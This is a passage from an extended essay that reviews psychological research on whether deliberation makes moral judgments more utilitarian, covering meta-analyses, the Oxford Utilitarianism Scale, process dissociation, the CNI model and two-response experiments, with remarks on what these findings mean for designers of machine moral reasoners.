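Experiments with load and depletion are just as inconsistent. *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* tested 311 Swedish students in its second experiment. Those in the load group first watched a seven-minute video while trying to ignore words on the screen, and some also had to remember seven-digit numbers while they answered. The load group gave utilitarian responses 46 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for the control group. The theory predicts a difference in this direction, but again it wasn't significant. The same paper cites a study of 65 people in which stress reduced utilitarian judgments about dilemmas like the footbridge case. But Patil and colleagues count the experiment on people who had gone 53 hours without sleep as a failure to find the predicted pattern.

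Trémolière and Bonnefon varied the number of lives at stake. Participants under heavy cognitive load were less willing to endorse killing one person to save five, but load made no difference when the killing would save 500. They had expected this, because they thought people would need little effort to reach the utilitarian answer when so many lives were at stake. Quinlan and Cohen report that critics take the same data as evidence against the claim that deliberation makes people more utilitarian. The number of lives affected people's answers only when they were distracted or in a hurry, which is odd if weighing the numbers takes effortful deliberation.

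*Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* (Zheng, Wang and Tian, 2025) reports experimental evidence against the theory. The researchers had 102 university students answer dilemmas while remembering either a complicated or a simple pattern of dots, and excluded five who remembered too few of the patterns. In half of the dilemmas, the students decided whether to act, for instance by diverting the trolley. In the other half, a friend was about to divert it and they decided whether to stop him, so the utilitarian response was to do nothing. When the students had to act themselves, they gave the utilitarian response 71 per cent of the time with the complicated pattern and 57 per cent with the simple one. When the friend was going to act, the figures were 70 and 75 per cent, and the difference was not significant.

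Zheng and colleagues think this happens because people hesitate to divert the trolley when they would be responsible for a death. On their account, considering that responsibility takes some thought, which cognitive load prevents. When the friend diverts the trolley, people hardly need to consider their own responsibility. If they are right, deliberation sometimes supports the deontological answer, which is the reverse of the pairing claim.

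I would not put much weight on one study of this size, in which load had no significant effect across all the dilemmas together. But a second experiment by the same team had a result in the same direction. Its dilemmas involved sacrificing members of the student's own family to save a larger group. Students under heavy load chose to save the larger group 50 per cent of the time, and those under light load 34 per cent.

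### Getting people to reflect

In 2012, Paxton, Ungar and Greene reported that people who took the Cognitive Reflection Test before judging moral dilemmas gave more utilitarian responses. The test consists of puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In one, five machines take five minutes to make five widgets, and people have to work out how long 100 machines take to make 100 widgets. Many people first think of 100 minutes, but the answer is five. Paxton and his colleagues took the more utilitarian responses as a sign that the puzzles had put people in a reflective frame of mind.

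FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in an online atlas of replication studies, records two attempts to repeat the result, by Cova and colleagues in 2018 and by Boyce and colleagues in 2023, and classes both as failures. The first had 298 participants, according to Rehren, compared with 92 and 72 in the original samples. Perhaps solving puzzles doesn't make people think harder about the task that follows, in which case the failures are no evidence against the pairing claim. Even so, the original result is no longer good evidence for it.

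### Putting the studies together

Experiments on the pairing claim have produced conflicting results. Patil and colleagues cite 12 papers that found the predicted pattern and 10 that did not. Counting papers is a poor way to decide, because it gives a paper with 67 students in Basel the same weight as one with 1,102 people in three countries. A meta-analysis combines the results statistically and gives more weight to the more precise ones.

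Rehren looked for English-language studies that used any of the four methods on adults' judgments about sacrificial dilemmas. He left out studies that asked what people would do instead of what they thought was right, a rule that would also exclude Zheng and colleagues. He ended up with 44 articles reporting 68 studies, with 14,003 participants. (Another four studies qualified but lacked the necessary statistics, and none of them had found a significant effect.)

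The pooled effect was g = 0.06 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.00 to 0.12, p = 0.057). The g value is the difference between the average scores of people who deliberated more and people who deliberated less, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. A positive g means the difference is in the direction the theory predicts. The effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, which is p below 0.05.

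An effect of 0.06 is tiny. Suppose you pick one person at random from each group. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, the chance that the person from the deliberating group has the more utilitarian score is

Φ(g / √2) = Φ(0.042) ≈ 51.7 per cent,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If deliberating made no difference at all, the chance would be 50 per cent. Or imagine a dilemma in which half of the less deliberative group endorses the sacrifice. In the more deliberative group, it would be about 52 or 53 per cent.

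Even 0.06 may be too high, because of publication bias. A study that splits 67 people into two groups needs an effect of nearly 0.5 to reach significance. If journals prefer significant results, the small studies they publish will mostly be ones that found large effects, whether by luck or not. Rehren found signs of this. Almost none of the smaller, less precise published studies had results that went against the theory, though chance alone should have produced some.

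Rehren tried two corrections for missing studies. The trim-and-fill method adds imaginary studies until the results are symmetrical around the average. It added 17, and the effect fell to −0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. PET-PEESE uses the relation between studies' precision and their effect sizes to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find. It gave −0.11, a statistically significant effect in the opposite direction to the one claimed. But PET-PEESE tends to over-correct, so Rehren thinks this figure may be better read as a sign of no effect than as a sign that deliberation makes people less utilitarian.

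Rehren also calculated the effect for various subsets of the studies:

| Studies included | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.06 | 0.00 to 0.12 |
| All, corrected by trim-and-fill | −0.02 | −0.09 to 0.05 |
| All, corrected by PET-PEESE | −0.11 | −0.20 to −0.02 |
| Peer-reviewed | 0.08 | 0.01 to 0.14 |
| Not peer-reviewed | −0.05 | −0.24 to 0.14 |
| Process dissociation | 0.11 | −0.01 to 0.23 |
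| Only personal dilemmas | 0.03 | −0.06 to 0.13 |
| Only high-conflict personal dilemmas | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Passed a manipulation check | 0.11 | 0.01 to 0.21 |
| Combined two or more methods | −0.09 | −0.18 to 0.00 |

The process-dissociation figure comes from 12 studies, with 2,577 people in total, that estimated utilitarian and deontological tendencies separately. It measures only the effect on the utilitarian tendency, so it is arguably the fairest test of whether deliberation strengthens utilitarian thinking. The estimate is nearly twice the overall one but not statistically significant (p = 0.079), and its interval is wide enough to include both no effect and an effect of 0.23.

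### Objections to the meta-analysis

Greene's team has said that the theory should be tested only with dilemmas that are both personal and high-conflict. A personal dilemma, such as the footbridge case, is roughly one in which someone does serious bodily harm to a particular victim, and not merely by redirecting an existing threat. A high-conflict dilemma is one that people disagree about substantially. Many of the studies used other dilemmas too, which could have diluted a real effect. Rehren found, however, that the effect was no larger in the studies that used only the recommended kind. This seems to me a good answer to the concern about dilution, especially as the theory's defenders chose the criteria.

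A more serious possibility is that the methods often failed to change how much people deliberated. Someone with eight seconds to answer may still deliberate, and someone with three minutes may spend them thinking about something else. Many researchers run a manipulation check, usually confirming that the hurried or distracted group answered faster or found the task harder. Rehren replies, correctly, that studies that passed such a check did not find significantly different effects from the others. But the pooled effect in the studies that passed was 0.11, significantly different from zero, which offers defenders of the theory some encouragement.

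I don't think they should take much. The figure of 0.11 is not corrected for publication bias, and it corresponds to only about a 53 per cent chance in the comparison of two random people. Rehren also tested many subsets, so some were likely to reach significance by luck. For example, studies of Europeans and studies of students each gave a significant 0.15, and Rehren knows of no version of the theory that predicts either result. If weak methods were the problem, combining several should help, but the studies that did so found a small effect in the opposite direction.

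Rehren may also have left out methods that work better. Some researchers have people judge dilemmas in a foreign language, but he cites several studies suggesting that this dampens emotion instead of increasing deliberation. Others put people in a sad mood, which is supposed to make them think more analytically. He knows of two such studies of sacrificial dilemmas, and neither clearly supports the theory, but he concedes that he did not search for more.

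Finally, many of the studies are weak. Their samples are often small, almost half report no manipulation check, and very few researchers registered their plans in advance. Averaging the results doesn't fix these problems. Rehren answers that defenders of the theory would gain little from this objection, since they would have to give up a large part of their own evidence. He replies similarly to the suggestion that all the methods failed, because experiments that changed nobody's thinking can't support the theory either. These are good replies to someone who cites the experiments in favour of the pairing claim, but they don't show that the claim is false, because studies too weak to support it may also be too weak to refute it.

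### People who reason more

Patil and colleagues defend the theory with a different kind of evidence. Across eight studies, they asked whether people who are better at reasoning, or more inclined to do it, are also more utilitarian. They didn't try to change how much anyone deliberated.

For ordinary sacrificial dilemmas, the researchers found on average no significant association between utilitarian judgments and results on logic problems, the Cognitive Reflection Test and questionnaires about thinking style. They calculated that the data were 2.45 times as likely if there was no association as if there was one, which they describe as inconclusive. In a separate study of 50 people, those who gave more utilitarian answers had a thicker cortex in part of the right prefrontal area, a region that researchers associate with deliberate reasoning.

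Process dissociation gave clearer results. People who reasoned more or better had stronger utilitarian tendencies, but the researchers found no support for a link between reasoning and deontological tendencies. To avoid relying on self-reports, they also included a game in which participants chose spaceships to travel to planets where aliens gave out treasure. The game measures how much each player repeats whatever choice last won treasure and how much they plan ahead using their knowledge of which ship goes where. The association between reasoning and utilitarian tendencies was significant for only some of the measures of reasoning, but it was significant when the researchers combined them.

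This is the best recent evidence that reasoning is linked to utilitarian judgment. It is also some evidence against the common suspicion that people give utilitarian answers mainly because they don't mind harming others. If that explained the link, good reasoners should have had weaker deontological tendencies, but Patil and colleagues found no sign of this.

But this correlation is weak evidence that deliberating about a dilemma makes someone more utilitarian. Patil and colleagues acknowledge that their studies are "purely correlational". People who like reasoning may differ from others in many ways, including how much moral philosophy they have read. They may also have learned to find utilitarian answers intuitive, much as an experienced chess player sees a good move without calculating. The researchers measured participants' general traits, in some cases years after the participants had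 judged the dilemmas, so nobody knows how much they deliberated at the time.

A designer could use this evidence to predict that keen reasoners will be somewhat more utilitarian than other people. But it gives no reason to expect that a person will become more utilitarian after thinking longer, which is what the experiments tried to test.

### Unproven or false?

Rehren concludes that his results undermine one important line of evidence for the theory. The results don't show that deliberation has no effect. With a p-value of 0.057, they narrowly fail to rule out zero, and they are also compatible with a small effect. If the true effect were 0.06, an experiment with two equal groups would need about 8,700 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, and the largest study in the meta-analysis had 2,686.

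The results count against a large effect. The upper limit of the confidence interval is 0.12, and an effect that size would move a dilemma that splits people evenly to about 55 per cent in favour of the sacrifice. The evidence is against the claim that hurrying or distracting people typically makes them much less utilitarian, and correcting for publication bias weakens the claim further.

The first of two complications is that 0.06 measures the effect of deadlines, memory tasks and similar methods, not of deliberation itself. If only a quarter of the participants deliberated more or less because of these methods, the effect on those people would be about four times the average. We don't know the real proportion, and we can't work it out from the usual manipulation checks.

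The results also vary far more than chance would explain, and Rehren attributes most of this variation to differences within studies. An average close to zero might therefore combine real effects in opposite directions, with deliberation making people more utilitarian about some dilemmas and less so about others, as the footbridge and lifeboat results in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* suggest. That pattern would support the pairing claim only if somebody could predict which dilemmas would show which effect.

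Quinlan and Cohen complain that dual-process theory predicts only the direction of deliberation's effect, not its size, and gives no independent way to tell when a dilemma will trigger the emotional process. If an experiment finds no effect, the theory's defenders can say that the emotional process wasn't active. The complaint seems fair to me, although Greene's team did specify that the effect should appear in high-conflict personal dilemmas, and the prediction did not do well there.

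Whether a design can rely on the pairing claim depends on how strong a version it needs. Suppose a hospital wants software to predict how its doctors will judge hard cases, and the designer assumes that tired or hurried doctors will be 20 percentage points less utilitarian than rested ones. The pooled evidence doesn't support an effect close to that size, so the designer would need data from the doctors themselves. It is much safer to assume only that reflection sometimes changes people's minds, but the designer couldn't use that assumption to predict the direction of the change.

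## Checking that trolley-style dilemmas measure utilitarian thinking

Researchers who test the pairing claim record only people's answers. A designer who models a utilitarian reasoner on those answers assumes that the people who gave them were thinking at least roughly as a utilitarian would. If they weren't, we would learn little about utilitarian thinking even from a large effect of deliberation on their answers.

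### Utilitarian or just counterintuitive?

Kant held that you must not lie even to prevent a murder. Most people find it obvious that you should lie, so the utilitarian response is the intuitive one here, unlike in the footbridge case, where the intuitive response is deontological.

Researchers had mostly compared counterintuitive utilitarian responses with intuitive deontological ones, so, as Kahane argues in *On the Wrong Track*, they couldn't tell whether the differences they found came from what people concluded or from how counterintuitive the conclusion was. He and his colleagues tried to separate the two with a brain-imaging study that included dilemmas about lying. They counted an answer as intuitive if at least 13 of 18 people gave it as their unreflective judgment, and then scanned a different group.

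People who agreed to push the stranger and people who refused to lie to prevent harm showed strikingly similar brain activity, although the first answer is utilitarian and the second is strongly deontological. Both answers are counterintuitive, and an answer's intuitiveness explained almost all of the differences that researchers had attributed to its content. If the pairing claim held across all of morality, brain activity should have differed considerably between the two answers.

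Kahane suggests replacing the pairing claim with a less surprising one, that intuitive judgments generally come from automatic processes and counterintuitive judgments from controlled ones. His own data support this only in part. People found the counterintuitive judgments harder, but they didn't take longer over them or show more activity in the brain areas that researchers associate with deliberate reasoning.

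According to Kahane, Greene said in personal communication that the theory was essentially meant to make this more general claim. That would reconcile the theory with the brain scans, but a designer could no longer use it to justify making the slow component utilitarian, because on this reading someone who thinks hard about the murderer case might end up refusing to lie.

Kahane also warns that even if most people who give utilitarian responses deliberate first, it does not follow that most people who deliberate give utilitarian responses. Suppose 20 people out of 100 would push the stranger, and 16 of them deliberated first. Of the 80 who would refuse, 24 deliberated and the rest answered intuitively. Then 80 per cent of those who would push deliberated, but 24 of the 40 people who deliberated would refuse.

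### What takes the effort

Dual-process theorists often describe the slow process as a cost-benefit analysis. In the footbridge case, this amounts to noticing that five is more than one. Kahane (2015), in *Sidetracked by trolleys*, finds it odd to suppose that noticing this takes much effort, or that only people who endorse pushing notice it. He also says that there is no dilemma for a real utilitarian.

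He thinks the effort goes into weighing two duties, one to save lives and one not to harm an innocent person. Some people conclude that saving five lives matters more in this emergency. They still believe the duty not to harm is real, and many of them would refuse a different sacrifice. Philosophers usually associate this kind of weighing with deontologists such as W. D. Ross, who held that we have several basic duties and must judge which is weightiest in each case. Someone can therefore reach a utilitarian response by deontological reasoning.

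One piece of evidence for this reading is that, when researchers offer both options, people who accept the sacrifice mostly say it is permissible rather than required. Utilitarians think you are required to do whatever produces the most welfare. Greene's early studies asked whether an action was "appropriate", which could mean either. A utilitarian should also sacrifice fifty people to save fifty-one. Kahane predicts that hardly anyone would, but he offers no data on that.

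Some of the original dilemmas were bad tests for a simpler reason, which is that answering "yes" to them wasn't utilitarian. One asked whether it was appropriate to murder an annoying architect, and researchers classified "yes" as a utilitarian judgment for years. The later restriction to high-conflict dilemmas excludes that case, but it also excludes one in which a surgeon could kill a patient and use his organs to save five others. The surgeon case is one of the clearest disagreements between utilitarians and deontologists, but it counts as low-conflict because almost everyone rejects the killing.

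Greene has a reasonable reply to part of this. He defines approval of pushing the stranger as characteristically consequentialist, whatever the person was thinking. Kahane also has no direct evidence that people weigh duties in the way he describes, and he admits that researchers have hardly looked. But if Greene's label covers any judgment that harms and benefits could justify, a designer can no longer use it to decide what kind of reasoning to put in the slow component.

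### Do people who would push care more about everyone?

Utilitarians care equally about everybody's welfare, including that of people they will never meet. If people accept sacrifices in trolley-style dilemmas for that reason, they should also be somewhat more willing than others to help distant strangers. Kahane, Everett and colleagues tested this in four online studies of Americans, with 194, 283, 190 and 232 participants (*‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*, 2015).

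In the first study, people who accepted more sacrifices scored higher on a questionnaire about psychopathic traits, with a correlation of 0.29. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.) They were also more lenient (correlation 0.25) about dishonesty at work, such as an executive padding his expenses by $3,000 a year. A utilitarian might break some conventional rules for the greater good, but this kind of dishonesty doesn't seem to serve it.

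The second study asked people to imagine a $100 bonus that they could keep or give to a charity for people in poor countries, with their employer doubling any gift. Those who accepted more sacrifices in the dilemmas said they would give slightly less (−0.12) and were a little more likely to agree that an action is rational only if it serves your own interests (0.16). Participants in general also accepted more sacrifices when their own lives were among those saved, as when someone hiding from enemy soldiers must smother a crying baby to avoid being found.

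The last two studies measured moral views more distinctive of utilitarians. In one, participants judged, for instance, whether people in great need abroad should come before people in lesser need at home. In the other, they faced "greater good" dilemmas, such as choosing between a charity that would save one life in their own country and one that would save more lives in another. Willingness to accept sacrifices had essentially no correlation with either set of views (no larger than 0.04 in either direction), even after controlling for psychopathic traits.

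A correlation of 0.29 means that psychopathic traits account for about 8 per cent of the variation in people's answers, and there was no significant link in the third study, so these results don't show that people who would push the stranger are psychopaths. Participants in the fourth study could also donate any part of a bonus of up to a dollar. People who accepted sacrifices gave no less than others, and people with impartial views gave no more. For a designer, the lack of correlation between accepting sacrifices and holding impartial views is more important, because it means that someone's answers to sacrificial dilemmas are a poor guide to how much they care about people in general.

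### The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale

*Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (Kahane, Everett and colleagues, 2017) presents a questionnaire that measures two parts of utilitarianism separately. Instrumental harm is the willingness to harm some people for a greater good. Impartial beneficence is the view that everyone's welfare matters equally, even when acting on that view requires great personal sacrifice.

The researchers began with 94 statements and showed them to 11 moral philosophers, including the utilitarian Peter Singer. They then gave a revised list of 77 to 960 people and used factor analysis, which finds groups of statements that people tend to answer alike. Nine statements remained, and people rate their agreement with each from 1 to 7. Four are about instrumental harm, including the claim that it is permissible to torture an innocent person to find a bomb that would kill hundreds. The other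 five are about impartial beneficence, including the claims that people have a duty to give a kidney to someone who needs one and that they should not favour those close to them.

The two parts are almost unrelated in ordinary people, with a correlation of 0.04 among the 960 and 0.14 in a second sample of 282. The correlation was 0.75 among 81 moral philosophers, mostly graduate students and academics. Philosophers learn that both parts follow from one principle, so they tend to accept both or neither. The figure for philosophers may be too high for the profession as a whole, because the researchers deliberately recruited from groups that lean towards utilitarianism and groups that lean against it.

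The second sample also filled in other questionnaires, with these correlations:

| Measure | Instrumental harm | Impartial beneficence |
|---|---|---|
| Psychopathic traits | 0.30 | 0.09 (not significant) |
| Empathic concern | −0.16 | 0.33 |
| Identifying with all humanity | −0.19 | 0.33 |
| Share of an imaginary $100 bonus donated | 0.03 (not significant) | 0.40 |
| Enjoyment of effortful thinking | −0.03 (not significant) | 0.06 (not significant) |
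| Impartial answers to "greater good" dilemmas | 0.07 (not significant) | 0.50 |
| Accepting the harm in sacrificial dilemmas | 0.32 | 0.21 |

Empathic people tend to score higher on impartial beneficence, which utilitarians regard as the core of their theory, and lower on instrumental harm. A researcher who used only sacrificial dilemmas would miss the first result, and empathy would look like an obstacle to utilitarian thinking. Enjoying hard thinking was not associated with either score, which counts slightly against the view that utilitarianism comes from reasoning.

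The bottom row is awkward for Kahane because people who scored high on impartial beneficence were also more willing to accept sacrifices, and this correlation was not significantly smaller than the one for instrumental harm. The researchers call the result "somewhat puzzling" and suggest that it might have arisen because they asked whether somebody else should push, where earlier work had asked "should you". But the 2015 study with the greater-good dilemmas had also asked about somebody else, and it found no link between accepting sacrifices and impartial views. Part of the explanation may be that one of the five beneficence statements says failing to help is as wrong as actively harming. Anyone who believes that has little reason to prefer five deaths by omission to one by pushing. So answers to sacrificial dilemmas probably contain only a little information about impartial concern.

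The two parts also seem to respond differently to intuition. Capraro, Everett and Earp (2019), in *Priming intuition disfavors instrumental harm but not impartial beneficence*, found that encouraging people to rely on intuition made them less willing to endorse instrumental harm but no less impartial. The first finding fits Greene's theory but needs some caution, because Rehren's pooled effect for experiments on deliberation was close to zero. If both findings are right, the pairing claim holds for instrumental harm but not for impartial beneficence.

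### Process dissociation

Even as a measure of attitudes to harm, the usual score is flawed because it can't distinguish people who care a lot about saving lives from people who have few qualms about killing. Process dissociation, which produced Patil and colleagues' clearest results, avoids this problem by estimating the utilitarian and deontological tendencies separately.

Researchers use two kinds of dilemma. In an incongruent dilemma, such as the footbridge case, the harm produces the better outcome, so the two tendencies favour opposite choices. In a congruent dilemma, such as whether to push the stranger off the bridge to save the trolley from a dent, the harm does more damage than it prevents, so both tendencies favour rejecting it.

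The method assumes that the utilitarian tendency decides a person's answer with probability U. When it doesn't, the deontological tendency decides with probability D. When neither does, the person accepts the harm. In congruent dilemmas people can reject the harm by either route, but in incongruent ones only the deontological route leads to rejection:

Rejection rate in congruent dilemmas = U + (1 − U) × D

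Rejection rate in incongruent dilemmas = (1 − U) × D

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves U, and rearranging the second gives D:

U = congruent rate − incongruent rate

D = incongruent rate / (1 − U)

Suppose Anna rejects the harm in 90 per cent of congruent dilemmas and 50 per cent of incongruent ones. Then U = 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40, and D = 0.50 / 0.60 = 0.83. Ben also rejects the harm in 50 per cent of incongruent dilemmas, so the usual score rates him as utilitarian as Anna. But he rejects the harm in only 60 per cent of congruent dilemmas, so his U is 0.10 and his D is 0.56. He quite often accepts harm that does no good, which a utilitarian would not do, and only the congruent dilemmas show this difference between him and Anna.

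Process dissociation therefore deals with the worry that utilitarian responses come only from indifference to harm, but not with Kahane's other worry. Someone can get a high U by preferring five strangers' lives to one, without giving up anything or treating a foreigner's life as equal to a neighbour's. Kahane and colleagues make this point, and it applies to the finding by Patil's team that better reasoners had a higher U.

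### The CNI model

In the usual dilemmas, the utilitarian response is always to act. A person who dislikes getting involved will look deontological, even if they have no particular view about killing. The CNI model measures this general preference for inaction (I) separately from sensitivity to consequences (C) and sensitivity to moral norms (N).

To estimate three parameters, researchers need more kinds of dilemma. They vary whether the benefits of acting exceed the costs, and whether a norm forbids the action or requires it:

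| Dilemma | Consequences favour | Norm favours |
|---|---|---|
| Norm forbids acting, benefits exceed costs | Acting | Not acting |
| Norm forbids acting, costs exceed benefits | Not acting | Not acting |
| Norm requires acting, benefits exceed costs | Acting | Acting |
| Norm requires acting, costs exceed benefits | Not acting | Acting |

The top row is the ordinary trolley problem. The model assumes that consequences decide the answer with probability C. If they don't, the norm decides with probability N, and if that doesn't either, the person stays out of it with probability I and acts otherwise. The chance of acting in the top row is therefore

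C + (1 − C) × (1 − N) × (1 − I).

With C = 0.3, N = 0.4 and I = 0.5, this is 0.30 + 0.21 = 0.51. An ordinary trolley study would record a utilitarian response 51 per cent of the time, but 21 of those 51 percentage points would come from responses that consequences did not influence.

*Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* (Ng, Luke and Gawronski, 2023) describes two studies in which cognitive load increased people's preference for inaction but did not change the other two parameters. If the researchers had used only ordinary trolley dilemmas, they could have mistaken this for a loss of utilitarian thinking.

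Ng and colleagues then looked at the effect of what people think about, whereas most earlier experiments had varied how much time or attention people had. In the first of three experiments, 165 people judged 48 dilemmas. Half had to think about reasons that justified their answers, and the other half had to go with their gut. On the trolley-style dilemmas, the two groups gave utilitarian responses about equally often. But the CNI analysis showed that thinking about reasons made people more sensitive to moral norms in all three experiments. It had no reproducible effect on their sensitivity to consequences.

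According to the pairing claim, thinking about reasons should instead have made people more sensitive to consequences. Spending longer on the dilemmas doesn't explain the result, because the effect didn't depend on how long people took. The third experiment also included a group who had to stop and think about their intuitions, and thinking about reasons still raised sensitivity to norms.

The first experiment, at least, has another possible explanation. The people in the reasons group knew that they would have to justify some of their answers, so they may have chosen answers they could easily defend, for example by saying "you shouldn't kill people". But a machine that has to explain its verdicts to the public is in much the same position, so a designer shouldn't assume that making it give reasons will make it more utilitarian.

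### Do the better methods assume what they should be testing?

Quinlan and Cohen think that neither process dissociation nor the CNI model solves the basic problem of inferring how people reason from the answers they give. They argue that such inferences rely on three assumptions: people use only the kinds of reasoning that the researchers have in mind (exclusivity), each kind always favours the same answer, and people never make mistakes in carrying it out. If half the participants say they would hit the switch, half may be utilitarians, but the participants may instead all reason the same way and make a lot of errors, or they may be guessing.

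Someone who answers every dilemma by tossing a coin rejects half of the harms in both congruent and incongruent dilemmas. Process dissociation correctly gives this person U = 0, but it also gives D = 0.50, which wrongly indicates a fairly strong deontological tendency. The CNI model gives C = 0, N = 0 and I = 0.5, correctly indicating that neither consequences nor norms affected the answers. So the charge of exclusivity is fair against process dissociation, while the CNI model can at least detect pure guessing. Neither can identify a participant who asks what a kind or honest person would do, because those answers have to be scored on the existing parameters.

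The charge about mistakes is more serious. Suppose Anna is distracted and gives the opposite of her intended answer one time in ten. Her rejection rate falls from 90 to 82 per cent in congruent dilemmas and stays at 50 per cent in incongruent ones. Her U drops from 0.40 to 0.32 and her D from 0.83 to 0.74, although her moral thinking hasn't changed. The same error rate would also cut C in the CNI model by a fifth. If both groups in an experiment make equally many mistakes, they can still be compared. But people under cognitive load or time pressure may well make more mistakes, and then a drop in U might reflect only those extra mistakes.

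Defenders' best reply concerns the assumption about fixed answers. They can say that U and C don't stand for hidden reasoning. A high C means, by definition, that someone's answers change when the balance of harms and benefits changes. Ng and colleagues say something similar about N, which they don't take as proof that anyone consciously thought about a norm. This reply works, but defenders give up a lot by making it, because the parameters become careful summaries of people's answers, and claims about how people reasoned need other evidence.

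Quinlan and Cohen also complain that research based on these assumptions can't test the theory. That is too strong as a criticism of the CNI model. Researchers estimate three parameters from four response rates, so the rates could fail to fit together, and in the first experiment by Ng and colleagues they did fit. Process dissociation estimates two parameters from two rates and has almost no room to fail. A good fit still doesn't prove that the labels are right, because a model with different processes might fit equally well. (Quinlan and Cohen, for their part, accept that the theory's proponents often describe it with more nuance than these assumptions allow.)

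### What a "utilitarian" module would learn

A government might want software to advise it on disaster relief. Suppose the designer collects people's considered answers to sacrificial dilemmas, trains the slow component on them and labels it the utilitarian module. The module would learn that it is often acceptable to kill one stranger to save five, but not how to treat foreigners or future generations, or what the rich owe the poor, because the standard dilemmas hardly ever raise those questions.

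Such a module might recommend flooding a village to save a town, but spend the whole relief budget at home when the same money would save more lives across the border. Its users would get utilitarianism's frightening permission to sacrifice some people for others, without the equal concern for everyone that inspires people.

The designer can check for this before anyone relies on the label. The greater-good dilemmas would show whether the module counts distant people equally, and swapping the nationalities in a case shouldn't change its verdict. Congruent dilemmas would show whether it has learned to accept harm only for good reasons or regardless of the reasons. If it accepts the harm in half of the incongruent dilemmas and 40 per cent of the congruent ones, it is reasoning like Ben.

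Alternatively, the designer could ignore the trolley answers and write a rule that adds up the expected welfare of everyone affected, counting each person equally. That module would be utilitarian whatever experiments on human deliberation showed. But the designer would have to defend the rule on moral grounds, and could no longer claim that people arrive at it when they stop and think.

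## Checking that moral judgment uses two processes

Even a perfect measure of how utilitarian people's answers are would not show how many processes produced them, or in what order. The claim about order is easier to check than the claim that there are two processes. It implies that many people who eventually give the utilitarian answer would have refused the sacrifice if they had to answer sooner.

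### Asking people twice

In the two-response method, participants answer every problem twice. They first give the answer that comes to mind, under a deadline and usually while remembering a pattern of dots, which should leave them little chance to deliberate. Then they see the problem again and take as long as they like to give a final answer.

Bago and De Neys used this method in the four studies of *The Intuitive Greater Good* (2019). In more than 70 per cent of the cases where the final answer was utilitarian, the first answer had been utilitarian too. If deliberation corrects intuition, most of those first answers should have been deontological.

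Some invented numbers show how to read that figure. Suppose 100 people answer a dilemma twice:

| First answer | Final answer | People |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Utilitarian | 45 |
| Deontological | Utilitarian | 15 |
| Utilitarian | Deontological | 12 |
| Deontological | Deontological | 28 |

Of the 60 people who finished with the utilitarian response, 45 (75 per cent) had started with it. The other 15 switched to it after deliberating, as the sequence claim describes, but 12 people switched away from it. Deliberation therefore raised the number of utilitarian answers only from 57 to 60, a change about as small as the average effect in Rehren's meta-analysis. The sequence claim is true of some of these people but describes the group poorly.

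The same thing happens with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer, like the one about the widgets. According to De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, people who solve these puzzles have often given the right answer at the first stage. Psychologists used to assume that they thought of the wrong answer first and then caught the mistake. De Neys also cites a large study in which hurrying or distracting people lowered their accuracy on classic reasoning problems only from 62 to 52 per cent.

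One objection is that people may deliberate a little before the first deadline. De Neys replies that shortening the deadline and making the memory task harder typically doesn't change the results, and that defenders of the older view got their own evidence from the same methods. But he concedes that no experiment can rule the objection out, because nobody has specified how many seconds of thinking count as deliberation.

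People may also repeat their first answer to be consistent. Someone who would otherwise have switched to the utilitarian response might stick with "no", which would raise the share. A comparison group that answers only once, without hurrying, can show whether this happens. The share also depends on the dilemma. If 80 per cent of first answers are utilitarian, the share could be 80 per cent even if people's first and final answers were unrelated. Still, the sequence claim predicts a low share, and none of these problems makes it likely that the true figure is close to zero.

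### Distracted people still notice the numbers

People who refuse the sacrifice may or may not have been tempted to accept it. If people must deliberate to appreciate the utilitarian side of a dilemma, those who answer by intuition alone shouldn't feel torn.

Białek and De Neys (2017), in *Dual processes and moral conflict*, tested this with cognitive load. Each participant judged four dilemmas. Two were the usual kind, in which killing one person or a small group would save five times as many. The other two were congruent dilemmas, in which the participant would kill five to save one. While judging them, participants had to remember either five dots scattered over a grid or an easy row of four.

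In the first study, people who refused to kill one to save five were 0.66 points less confident, on a seven-point scale, than when they refused to kill five to save one. The gap was 0.64 points in the second study. In the third, participants instead rated how hard the decision was and how conflicted they felt, and the ratings were 0.60 points higher for the usual dilemmas. The harder dot pattern did not significantly change any of these gaps. Across the 175 people who gave deontological responses, the data were about 43 times as likely under a model in which only the type of dilemma mattered as under one in which load changed its effect.

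Białek and De Neys conclude that people have deontological and utilitarian intuitions at the same time. The results do show that people notice the numbers without much effort, as Kahane would expect, but someone can notice them without being drawn to the utilitarian answer.

The design also has weaknesses. The researchers excluded about a quarter of the participants for getting the dots wrong, so those left in the heavy-load group may have had spare memory capacity. Three of the four dilemmas were about redirecting a threat, as in the switch case, where Greene expects little emotional resistance. Only the fourth, in which you would have to blow up a tour guide stuck in the mouth of a cave, is much like the footbridge case.

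The answers themselves fit the theory in only one of the studies. Heavy cognitive load made people less willing to make the sacrifice when they were asked "would you pull the lever?", but not when they were asked whether pulling it is morally acceptable.

### Two intuitions at once

Białek and De Neys call their alternative a hybrid model, which is unrelated to the machines called hybrid designs. In their model, intuition produces both responses, and the stronger one becomes the first answer. If the two are almost equally strong, the person feels unsure and deliberates.

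Suppose we rate the strength of each intuition from 0 to 1, and people deliberate whenever the two are less than 0.2 apart. Carla's aversion to pushing the stranger is 0.9 and her wish to save the five is 0.3, so she refuses at once. David's are 0.6 and 0.5, so he feels torn and keeps thinking, though he would also refuse if you hurried him. Emma's are 0.3 and 0.8, so she would push without deliberating. Her case contradicts the sequence claim, and Bago and De Neys found many people like her.

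De Neys has another argument for the hybrid model, which doesn't depend on experiments. It starts from the puzzle that Ashton and Franklin describe, that people can't detect a problem with their intuition by deliberating unless they are deliberating already. De Neys goes through the usual ways out and rejects them all:

- Perhaps some shallow, effortless deliberation is always on the lookout for conflict. If shallow deliberation can work out the second answer, that answer never required hard thinking. If it can't, it has nothing to compare with the intuition.
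- Perhaps a third system does the comparing. It would still have to wait for the second system's answer.
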